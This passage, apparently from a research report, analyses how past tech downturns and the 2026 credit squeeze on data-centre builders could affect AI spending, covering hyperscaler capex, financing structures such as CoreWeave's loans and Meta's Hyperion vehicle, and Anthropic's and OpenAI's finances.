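| Downturn | Company | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Amazon | $135m (2000) | $50m (2001) | −63% |
| 2001 | Microsoft | $781m (nine months to March 2001) | $488m (nine months to March 2002) | −38% |
| 2008–09 | Google | $2.4bn (2008) | $0.8bn (2009) | −66% |
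| 2008–09 | Microsoft | $3.1bn (2008–09) | $2.0bn (2009–10) | −37% |
| 2008–09 | Amazon | $333m (2008) | $373m (2009) | +12% |
| 2022–23 | Meta | $32.0bn (2022) | $28.1bn (2023) | −12% |
| 2022–23 | Alphabet | $31.5bn (2022) | $32.3bn (2023) | +2% |
| 2022–23 | Amazon | $63.6bn (2022) | $52.7bn (2023) | −17% |
| 2022–23 | Microsoft | $23.9bn (2021–22) | $28.1bn (2022–23) | +18% |

### Amazon and Microsoft in 2001

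Amazon had $1.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2000 and $609 million six months later, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2001). It owed about $2 billion. Since June 2000, Ravi Suria, a credit analyst at Lehman Brothers, had been telling investors to avoid the company's bonds. In *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (2001), he wrote that Amazon would probably have trouble paying its bills later that year.

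Amazon survived the downturn partly by cutting costs. It laid off about 15% of its staff and reduced its capital spending by almost two-thirds, although sales still grew by 13%. Jeff Bezos, its founder, told shareholders in Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* that the company had spent almost two years working on little except lowering costs. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, rose from minus $170 million in 2001 to $135 million in 2002 (Amazon, 2003).

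Amazon was also lucky. It had sold €690 million of bonds in Europe in February 2000, a few weeks before the Nasdaq peaked, and those bonds would have been much harder to sell that autumn. The internet company AOL bought $100 million of Amazon's shares in July 2001.

Microsoft had none of these problems. Its operating cash flow rose from $9.8 billion to $11.1 billion between the two nine-month periods in the table, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q for the Period Ending 03/31/2002* (2002), yet it cut its capital spending by more than a third. By June 2002 it had $38.7 billion in cash and short-term investments (Microsoft, 2003), enough for more than 50 years of capital spending at that rate. As a software company, Microsoft needed little equipment, and it evidently thought it could manage with less for a while.

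### Google's cut in 2009

Google made the deepest cut in the table even though it was in excellent financial health. It had no significant debt, and its operating cash flow rose from $7.9 billion in 2008 to $9.3 billion in 2009. Outside shareholders could not have forced the cut, because Google's founders and chief executive held about two-thirds of the votes. But revenue growth slowed from 31% in 2008 to 9% in 2009, and a company that has been building data centres for fast growth can pause when growth slows.

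Google's capital spending fell from $842 million in the first quarter of 2008 to $139 million in the second quarter of 2009. It began to fall in the spring of 2008, months before Lehman Brothers failed, so the credit crisis can't have been the original cause. Annual spending jumped to $4 billion in 2010, but nearly half of that was the purchase of an office building in New York. Spending on everything else was only about back to its 2008 level.

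Microsoft reacted later. In January 2009 it announced the first companywide layoffs in its history, up to 5,000 jobs, and said it would trim its planned capital spending. Most of the fall in that spending came in the following financial year, when its operating cash flow was rising again. Amazon spent more in 2009 because its sales grew by 28% that year.

Expected growth explains these three decisions better than access to money does, which weakens the case that rich companies would keep funding AI through a revenue shortfall.

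### Meta's retreat in 2022 and 2023

Meta is the closest precedent for an AI bust, because investors turned against it while it was increasing its spending on AI. Its shares fell by more than 75% between September 2021 and early November 2022. Apple's new privacy rules had made Meta's advertising less effective, users were shifting their time to TikTok, and Meta's Reality Labs division was losing billions of dollars a year on headsets and virtual worlds.

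On 26 October 2022 Meta forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 and attributed nearly all of the growth to AI capacity. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Two weeks later the company laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its staff, and lowered the top of the range to $37 billion. In February 2023 it cut the forecast to $30 billion to $33 billion. It announced another 10,000 layoffs in March and cut the forecast again in July, to $27 billion to $30 billion. It spent $28.1 billion that year, 23% less than the middle of its first forecast.

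Meta seems to have cut AI spending much less than the total suggests. It attributed the February cut to its switch to a cheaper data centre design that could handle both AI and other computing. It attributed the July cut to savings on non-AI servers and to late deliveries that pushed some spending into 2024. Companies tend to describe their cuts favourably, and Meta did not publish its AI spending separately, so outsiders cannot check these explanations. But it released its first Llama language models during the cuts, and in January 2024 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year.

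Meta acquired some of its AI capacity by accident while trying to catch up with TikTok. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had run short of chips for recommending short videos, so it ordered enough for that purpose and then doubled the order in case something else came along. The chips were useful for language models soon afterwards. Under stricter financial controls, Meta would not have bought the extra chips.

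Meta's capital spending reached $39.2 billion in 2024, slightly more than the top of the range it had first given for 2023, so the retreat delayed its spending by about a year. The delay to AI was probably shorter, given what Meta chose to cut. The slump in its share price was also brief, as the shares nearly tripled in 2023.

Meta's operating cash flow was about $50 billion in 2022, against $32 billion of capital spending and $28 billion of share buybacks, so it could have carried out its original plan. Outside investors could not make Zuckerberg change the plan, since he controlled most of the votes. Altimeter, an investment firm with a small stake, published a letter in October 2022 asking for fewer staff, lower capital spending and a limit on spending on virtual worlds. Zuckerberg eventually cut more staff than Altimeter had asked, but losses at Reality Labs, the virtual-worlds division,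 rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. Voting control therefore protected the project that shareholders liked least. Zuckerberg still cared about the share price, which also affects employees because Meta pays them partly in shares.

The other three companies also laid people off in this period, about 27,000 at Amazon, 12,000 at Alphabet and 10,000 at Microsoft, but none made deep cuts to computing. Most of the fall in Amazon's capital spending came from warehouses and transport, which it had overbuilt during the pandemic, though it also cut spending on its cloud business by about 11%, from $27.8 billion to $24.8 billion. Alphabet kept its total spending level by spending less on offices and more on servers. Microsoft raised its spending and put billions more into OpenAI. In 2009, by contrast, American companies cut spending on buildings and equipment much more than spending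 on research staff. By 2023 these four companies seem to have treated data centres as the part of the budget to protect, at least while they had plenty of cash.

### Spending overtakes cash flow in 2026

Capital spending was about 4% of Microsoft's operating cash flow in 2001–02, 30% of Google's in 2008 and 63% of Meta's in 2022. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it was 121% of Alphabet's in the third quarter of 2026.

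Epoch AI had predicted this by fitting growth curves to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The date moves by a quarter or so depending on where the fit begins and whether it adjusts for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon's busy Christmas. The method also doesn't account for the possibility that AI spending will make cash flow grow faster.

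Epoch AI's trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but it happened sooner at both. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). Meta's followed one quarter later. A single bad quarter can mislead, though. Alphabet's third quarter included a European fine and a build-up of AI chips that it was about to sell to others, and its operating cash flow for the first nine months was still 13% higher than a year earlier.

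The four largest companies together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow | Forecast capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | −$42.4bn (12 months) | about $220bn |
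| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn (quarter) | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn (quarter) | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | positive | about $170bn |

Over the previous 12 months the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta gave no forecast. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

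Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Someone looking only at the spending totals could easily mistake delays like this for the start of a bust.

Investors had begun to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's and Meta's shares each fell by about 7% after they reported results. Shares in Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, rose by about 4%. None of the companies cut its spending plans in response.

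Investors were also worried about the older businesses that pay for much of the AI spending. Revenue from Google Search grew by 12%, down from 19% at the start of the year, and analysts feared that AI was taking its users. Amazon's advertising sales also grew more slowly than expected. A weak advertising market could cause a bust even if demand for AI held up, because it would reduce the cash available for data centres. Weak advertising helped push Meta to cut back in 2022.

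Changes in share prices can distort these companies' reported profits without affecting their cash. Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion for the second quarter, but 69% of it was unrealised gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its investments, nearly all of it unrealised. A collapse in AI valuations would produce large losses of this kind, but they would be little evidence of whether Alphabet could still pay its builders.

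### Founder control when the money comes from outside

Alphabet more than covered its third-quarter gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no shares. Meta has needed less outside money so far. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it had over $82 billion in cash and securities. But Meta's 2026 forecast implies spending of at least $49 billion, and perhaps $59 billion, in the fourth quarter. If spending stayed at that level and operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level of about $33 billion, the cash and securities would last three to five quarters. This calculation is pessimistic because Meta's revenue is growing, but its managers were worried too. In May they gave the board forecasts showing that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according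 to a company filing cited in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026).

Raising that money by selling ordinary shares would have weakened Zuckerberg's control. He owns about 13.4% of the company but has 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Share buybacks had helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013, but Meta stopped them to save cash and made none for four quarters, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. According to the filing, Meta could raise about $700 billion from share sales before he lost his majority, but he told a committee of directors that he would not support any significant sale that reduced his voting power.

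After eight months and 33 committee meetings, the two sides agreed on a new class of non-voting shares, which Meta can sell from January 2027. The committee wanted them soon because "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", and it named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as rivals for the same money. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that some shareholders have sued to block the plan.

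In 2022, Zuckerberg's voting control let him ignore a shareholder's letter because Meta was spending its own cash. He can still refuse to cut spending, and he may be more willing than most chief executives to keep building through a slump. But he can't make anyone buy new shares, and in a bust investors may demand a lower price for shares that carry no vote. Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, so their managers are more exposed to shareholders who want cuts, though neither company has to consult a founder before raising money.

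### If Amazon had to live within its cash flow

In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Its capital spending, net of incentives and property sales, was therefore $210.7 billion. If lenders and shareholders refused to give Amazon any more money and it kept its savings, it would have to cut that spending by $42.4 billion, or 20%.

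That would still leave $168.3 billion, about 30% more than Amazon spent in 2025. Computing power per dollar usually rises 30% a year, so a chip budget cut by 20% would still buy slightly more computing power than the year before.

The result is very sensitive to what happens to the business in the meantime:

| What happens to operating cash flow | Capital spending Amazon could afford | Compared with the 12 months to September 2026 |
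|---|---|---|
| Grows by 23%, the industry trend | $207bn | −2% |
| Stays the same | $168bn | −20% |
| Falls by 20% | $135bn | −36% |

In a pure credit crunch, with customers still buying, the first row is the most likely, and Amazon's spending would level off. If it had planned to spend 30% more, or about $274 billion, it would fall short of that plan by roughly a quarter. The third row is closer to a revenue shortfall, in which cloud customers cut back too. Amazon might then spend even less than it could afford, as Google did in 2009.

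Amazon could also protect AI by making most of its cuts elsewhere, as it did in 2023. In the third quarter, its capital spending was $51.1 billion for its cloud business and $27.6 billion for everything else, including warehouses and robots. If those proportions held for the whole year, halving the non-cloud spending would save about $37 billion, most of the $42.4 billion it needed.

The cut could be larger, because spending has been accelerating and $78.7 billion in one quarter is far more than a quarter of the 12-month total. But Amazon's forecast for the year suggests that this pace won't last into the winter, so the 12-month total is a better basis for the estimate. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company can fund its plan, and he expects cloud sales to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If he is right, cash flow may catch up with spending before Amazon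 has to make a cut.

Alphabet would find it harder to cut spending than Google did in 2009. At the end of September it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, such as computing capacity and energy, and had another $152 billion of other obligations and leases that had not yet started. The purchases alone are about five times its operating cash flow over the previous year. Payments for them are due over many years, so they would slow a cut but not prevent it. If Alphabet's cash flow also fell, it would have to borrow, sell shares at bust prices or ask its suppliers to release it from some of its contracts.

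## The 2026 credit squeeze on data centre builders

Alphabet and Amazon can cover a cash shortfall by borrowing or selling shares, because investors know they have large, profitable businesses. Neoclouds and the developers that build data centres for other companies can offer lenders much less reassurance. In the autumn of 2026, many lenders refused to fund them or charged them far more, even though demand for computing power still exceeded supply. This is the closest test so far of how a credit crunch would affect AI.

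Part of the pressure came from outside AI. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes how rising energy prices pushed up inflation, which led central banks to raise interest rates. *Credit Crunch* (Zitron, 2026), an essay by a prominent critic of the AI boom, reports that in early October investors could earn more than 5.3% a year by lending to the US government for ten years. Data centre builders had to offer more than that, because lending to them is much riskier. Like Commerzbank's customers in 2008, some of them would have struggled to borrow even if nothing in their own business had changed.

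### From June to December

Shares in companies that supply data centres with power, cooling and cable began falling in June, as the South Korean memory makers' shares did. By mid-November these suppliers had lost $4.2 trillion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). Caterpillar, which makes gas generators, lost 44%, and the fibre maker Corning lost about half, according to Financial Times figures repeated in Коммерсантъ's *FT* (2026). But the suppliers had gained $9.4 trillion in the year before June, so they were still worth about $5 trillion more than in mid-2025.

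Borrowing fell too. The most quoted figure is the drop in AI-related debt issues from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. That 80% fall exaggerates the squeeze, because June was exceptional:

| Period in 2026 | AI-related debt issued | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May | $236bn | $47bn |
| June | $113bn | $113bn |
| July and August | $94bn | $47bn |
| September | $23bn | $23bn |
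| October to December (forecast) | $104bn | $35bn |

The monthly figures and the $466 billion total to September come from a Morgan Stanley analysis reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. The total to May and Morgan Stanley's forecast of $570 billion for the year come from Minevich (2026), *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. The other two rows are calculated by subtraction, assuming that all the totals count the same debt. On these numbers, debt issuance was as fast in July and August as in the spring.

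Morgan Stanley called September a pause and did not think lenders were short of money. Companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, local opposition was holding up projects, and the jump in interest rates was forcing some builders to renegotiate their deals.

Prices in October suggested that investors were more worried than that. Investors can insure a company's debt by buying credit default swaps, which cost more when default looks more likely. On 8 October the cost for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, closed at a record 2.61% a year, or $261,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. By the end of the month the cost for Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX had risen to levels more typical of low-rated borrowers, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026).

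Oracle's biggest problem was a planned campus in New Mexico called Project Jupiter. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice to try to delay its payments. Force majeure clauses excuse a company from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them. By early October, about $18 billion of loans for the project were trading at 84 cents on the dollar, Zitron reported. A price that low discourages new lending, because a loan that pays 7% a year yields 8.3% to an investor who buys it at 84 cents, and that investor has no reason to fund a similar campus at 7%.

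CoreWeave's shares fell by almost a quarter in one week in mid-October, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The yield on its bonds due in 2031, the annual return to someone who buys them at the market price, passed 16%. Minevich reported a Reuters calculation that investors were pricing in a 63% chance of default within five years. Such estimates tend to be too high, because investors want a reward for bearing risk as well as compensation for expected losses.

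Shares fell most sharply after the Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, which investors feared would hold up data centre construction. On 5 November an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By then CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, had lost at least half their value since 6 October. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft fell by only 2% to 2.5% on 5 November, so investors were treating builders that depended on lenders differently from those that did not.

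Shares had partly recovered by December. trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026) reported that on 1 December the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, closed above its average for the previous 21 trading days for the first time in six weeks. There was less sign of a recovery in lending. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that the US government's ten-year borrowing cost was still 5.08% on 2 December, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

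### A loan secured on chips and contracts

CoreWeave signs a contract with a customer before it borrows to buy chips. Microsoft, for example, agrees to rent chips for several years, and CoreWeave borrows most of their cost against that contract. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. If CoreWeave fails, the lenders can claim the chips and the income from the contract.

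Lenders charge little for such loans because they are relying on the customer's ability to pay. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs around 7% a year because most of its customers have excellent credit ratings. Much of this money comes from private credit funds. Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave in 2024, and a Canadian pension manager joined it.

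The 16% yield applies to CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular chips or contracts. A fall in their price raises the cost of financing the next data centre, though not the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. Suppose a $10 billion project gets $8 billion from secured lenders at 7% and $2 billion from unsecured bonds. The annual interest is $740 million if the bonds pay 9% and $880 million, almost a fifth more, if they pay 16%. The customer would then have to pay a higher rent to keep the project profitable.

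The secured loans can also outlast the customer contracts that back them. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that one loan runs about 24 months longer than the average contract behind it. If CoreWeave borrowed $1 billion at 7%, to be repaid in equal instalments over five years, and the customer left after three, it would still owe about $440 million. It would have to earn that by renting out three-year-old chips at whatever the market price was by then.

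CoreWeave has a longer mismatch on its buildings, which it leases for 15 years or more while renting the capacity to customers for shorter periods, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh. In a boom it can raise its prices while its rent stays the same, but in a bust it would owe more than a decade of rent on buildings its customers no longer wanted. The Times put CoreWeave's total liabilities at $72 billion.

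### A special-purpose vehicle for Meta's campus

Meta wanted to build Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, without borrowing all the money itself. It formed a joint venture in which it owns 20% and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, own 80%. Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up only to finance this project), then raised about $27 billion of debt. That was around 90% of the project's value, according to the Brookings version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, as cited by Schmedders.

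The project repays its lenders from the rent Meta pays on the campus. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that it has only $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes in debt payments, so it could not make those payments in full if its income fell by more than 11%. Lenders accepted this small margin because the income comes from Meta.

Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave each time they come up for renewal, every four years. If it does, the venture sells the campus, and Meta has to make up the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. Meta would probably pay, but lenders who thought they had 20 years of rent can count on only four, and after that they depend on Meta's promise to cover a shortfall.

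In a bust, this arrangement would let Meta stop using the campus without paying two decades of rent. At worst, Meta would have to cover the cost of the guarantee. The lenders would be left with a building that another company might want only at a much lower price. A second campus, in El Paso, Texas, has a similar structure. BlackRock's funds own 80% of it, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla owes about $12.5 billion.

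### Nvidia's guarantees

During the telecom boom, Lucent lent its customers money to buy its equipment. Nvidia's vendor financing also includes promises that cost it nothing until a customer gets into trouble.

The largest guarantee is for a campus in Ohio that a developer is building for OpenAI. The developer's lenders want to know who will pay the rent for many years. OpenAI had no credit rating in March 2026 and still needs outside money, so its promise to pay is not enough for them. Nvidia has therefore agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the lease payments if OpenAI stops paying, Minevich reported. The developer can borrow on better terms, OpenAI gets its data centre, and Nvidia gains a customer with room for more of its chips.

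Nvidia has also promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. This should protect CoreWeave from a temporary fall in demand, but in October investors still wanted a return of more than 16% on its bonds. Either they thought the promise covered too little of what CoreWeave owes, or they doubted that it would help unsecured lenders.

A guarantee from a company as profitable as Nvidia is worth a lot if one customer fails for its own reasons, but less in an AI bust, because OpenAI would be most likely to miss its rent when Nvidia's chip sales were falling too. Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion of market value between 6 October and mid-November, though some of the fall reflected the company's own troubles, as Congress had summoned its co-founder, Jensen Huang, to testify.

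Like Lucent's loans, these promises make it hard to tell how much demand is real. The ECB complained that such deals, also called circular financing, were "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

### How one customer's cutback could spread

Meta is involved in all three structures. It leases Hyperion, rents chips from CoreWeave and buys chips from Nvidia. Suppose that in 2027 it decides it has enough computing power and stops signing new contracts, but keeps paying for those it has already signed.

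When Meta's contracts ended, CoreWeave would have to find new tenants for older chips while still repaying the loans. Its lenders would expect this and charge more for new loans straight away. Investors in Hyperion's debt would worry that Meta might leave at the next renewal, so the debt would lose value even though every payment had arrived on time. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to Meta, and if CoreWeave could not find other tenants, Nvidia would also have to buy the capacity Meta had given up.

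Schmedders makes this argument about tech giants in general, and stresses that no large customer has to default for it to happen. A small example came in late October, when the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, meaning it might later lower the rating. S&P did the same for the vehicles behind Hyperion and El Paso.

The same investors also appear in many of the deals, so losses on one project can reduce the money for others. Blue Owl, for example, is involved in both Hyperion and Project Jupiter. The bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into an Oracle data centre, then sold about half of each by late October. The builders already had the money, so the sales took nothing from either project, but they showed that one of the largest buyers wanted less of this debt. That could make it harder for the next developer to sell some.

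The ECB gave a similar warning in November. It thought a fall in AI assets would do banks little direct harm but could hurt them through their links with funds and other lenders that hold AI debt. Companies had sold large amounts of that debt outside the United States. By Morgan Stanley's count, the biggest technology companies had issued about $72 billion of debt in currencies other than the dollar by September.

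Contracts would slow this chain down. If Meta kept paying, CoreWeave would have time to find other customers, which would not have been difficult in late 2026. The danger is greater if several large customers cut back together, as they did with memory chips in 2018, because nobody would be left to take over the capacity.

### Which money would last longest

This ranking lists the sources of money for AI computing from hardest to easiest for frightened investors to withhold. The amounts cover different periods and partly overlap.

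| Source | Rough amount | What would cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow | over $650bn a year | Weak advertising or cloud sales |
| Bonds sold by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $132bn in the main US market, January to September 2026 | Investors reaching their limit for one industry |
| Project debt with a highly rated tenant | about $40bn for Meta's two vehicles | Doubts about the tenant's plans |
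| Loans secured on chips and contracts | probably tens of billions | Contracts ending before the loans do |
| Projects that a supplier guarantees | up to $105bn for the Ohio campus | A fall in the supplier's own sales |
| Borrowing by Oracle and similar companies | $18bn for Project Jupiter alone | Higher interest rates or a lower credit rating |
| Neoclouds' unsecured bonds, and share sales by builders without profits | hundreds of billions still to raise | Any loss of confidence |

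The cash flow figure adds the latest annual totals for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to at least $170 billion for Microsoft, whose cash flow still covers its spending. The four companies can also borrow a great deal. Morgan Stanley calculated that they had more cash than debt and a typical credit rating near the top of the scale, and it thought higher interest rates would affect them little.

But even the hyperscalers can borrow only so much, because investors avoid holding too much debt from one industry. 赵's *AI债务泡沫要破了？* reports that a Goldman Sachs trader said in July that $25 billion of new AI bonds was enough to strain the market, which had previously absorbed $75 billion. Goldman also estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $510 billion more before they owed as much as America's big banks. They are expected to spend $5.8 trillion on AI from 2025 to 2030.

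Banks have limits of this kind too. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg the bank had almost reached its lending limit for the sector. Banks normally make room for new loans by passing some of the risk to insurers and other investors, but bankers were finding that harder by October. A bank at its limit would have to turn away sound borrowers as well as weak ones.

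Project debt and chip loans rank in the middle because existing deals are fairly safe, but new ones depend on lenders' confidence. Hyperion already has its $27 billion, and its lenders can't demand early repayment just because AI has become unpopular. A developer that wants to build a similar project has to persuade investors who have just seen Hyperion's bonds fall.

The unsecured borrowers and newly listed companies at the bottom have the most left to raise. SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned developer, needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, mostly with OpenAI, and has not yet finished a data centre, according to a Financial Times report cited by Parekh. Nebius planned five gigawatts of data centres at a cost of $250 billion and had raised perhaps a fifth of that. Both plans were fragile before the squeeze because neither company had income close to the amounts it needed.

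A credit crunch limited to weaker borrowers could remove roughly a fifth of a year's AI funding. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX sold $254 billion of the $466 billion of AI debt issued by September, so the other borrowers, treated here as the weaker ones, sold $212 billion, or 45%. At that share of the $570 billion forecast for the year, they would borrow about $260 billion. All the debt and the hyperscalers' cash flow together come to about $1.2 trillion. This estimate of the loss is probably too high, because richer companies would take over some of the abandoned projects and some of the debt only replaces older debt. But a crunch would hit research harder if it also stopped the labs from raising money.

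### What the squeeze has stopped so far

The clearest losses are stock market listings. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reports that Firmus, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, shelved a listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy put a listing at a $50 billion valuation on hold. Both companies now have to raise money privately or build more slowly.

Project Jupiter is the most prominent building project in trouble, but lenders did not cause all of its difficulties, because Oracle also faced local opposition. Most of the other delays have even less to do with credit. Parekh cites a count by the data firm RegLayer of at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, but the common obstacles were permits, electricity and local opposition. Microsoft pulled out of a planned site in Loughton, England, run by the neocloud Nscale,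 where the grid was not expected to supply power until the 2030s. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American data centres credible, so many of the projects now being cancelled would probably never have opened.

Delays can still turn into cancellations. Nscale has a $45 billion deal to supply Anthropic, but Anthropic can cancel it if a large project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. If lenders made it wait six months for money, it might lose the contract it needs to get the loan. Microsoft has also tightened its oversight of projects by Nscale, Nebius and another builder, IREN, according to Bloomberg.

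The squeeze had not reduced the hyperscalers' spending plans by early December, and the strongest companies could still borrow. Ma reported that Microsoft raised $25 billion of debt and SpaceX closed $40 billion around the end of October. The two deals came to almost three times the whole market's total for September. Despite its troubles, Oracle announced on 2 November that it would raise $20 billion from bonds and shares. Bank of America analysts still thought plenty of money was available for highly rated companies and for projects that suppliers guaranteed.

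The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. That figure includes companies bought by rivals, though, and their chips would keep running after a takeover. Gartner's revenue forecast is more worrying for AI progress. The firm estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments and will earn at most $3.6 trillion from AI. If that is right, the hyperscalers will eventually have their own reasons to cut back, whatever lenders do.

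Any loss of computing power from the squeeze will be delayed. Most data centres whose builders failed to get a loan in October 2026 would have opened in 2028, and chips that companies had already paid for kept arriving. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that construction pauses put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. They were thinking mainly of pauses caused by politics, but a project that stops for a permit may have to borrow again at the new interest rate when it restarts.

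## OpenAI and Anthropic without new money

Many of the data centres that worried lenders in 2026 were for OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither lab has an older business to support it, as Google does with advertising. If investors stopped funding AI, each lab would have to rely on its savings and revenue. Anthropic could probably do that until about 2030 even if its sales stopped growing. OpenAI would need new money by about mid-2028, possibly in 2027.

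### Anthropic's operating results and paper losses

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts to do so. Most of the losses in those accounts were not money the company had spent.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | −$8.1bn | −$42bn |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3bn | −$0.7bn | −$80.7bn |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$23.3bn |

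The 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, as Dina (2026) explains in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The rest come from the versions Anthropic published in October and November.

The gap between the last two columns is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's valuation rises, the shares it owes noteholders become more valuable, and it must record the increase as a loss. If a note converts into $1 billion of shares and the valuation then triples, Anthropic records a $2 billion loss but pays no cash. Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of the first-half loss to this effect. A crash in Anthropic's valuation would have produced a paper profit under the same rule.

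The operating result excludes these changes and includes the cost of training new models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for the third-quarter loss. The company had spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

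Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). For every dollar it spent on compute, including training, it earned about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

The company has therefore spent very little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion by June and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It then raised $91.6 billion from the public in November and another $26.0 billion from seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). It sold the shares at $83, above its estimated range of $70 to $78, less than two weeks after the worst day of the November sell-off. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr,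 *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Tully had reported expectations of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion in October, so investors were still keen, but less so than before.

More than a fifth of the new money came from companies that sell Anthropic chips and cloud services. Much of their share will return to them as payment, which makes it a form of vendor financing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The new money brings that to about $264 billion, before fees.

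### What Anthropic has promised to pay

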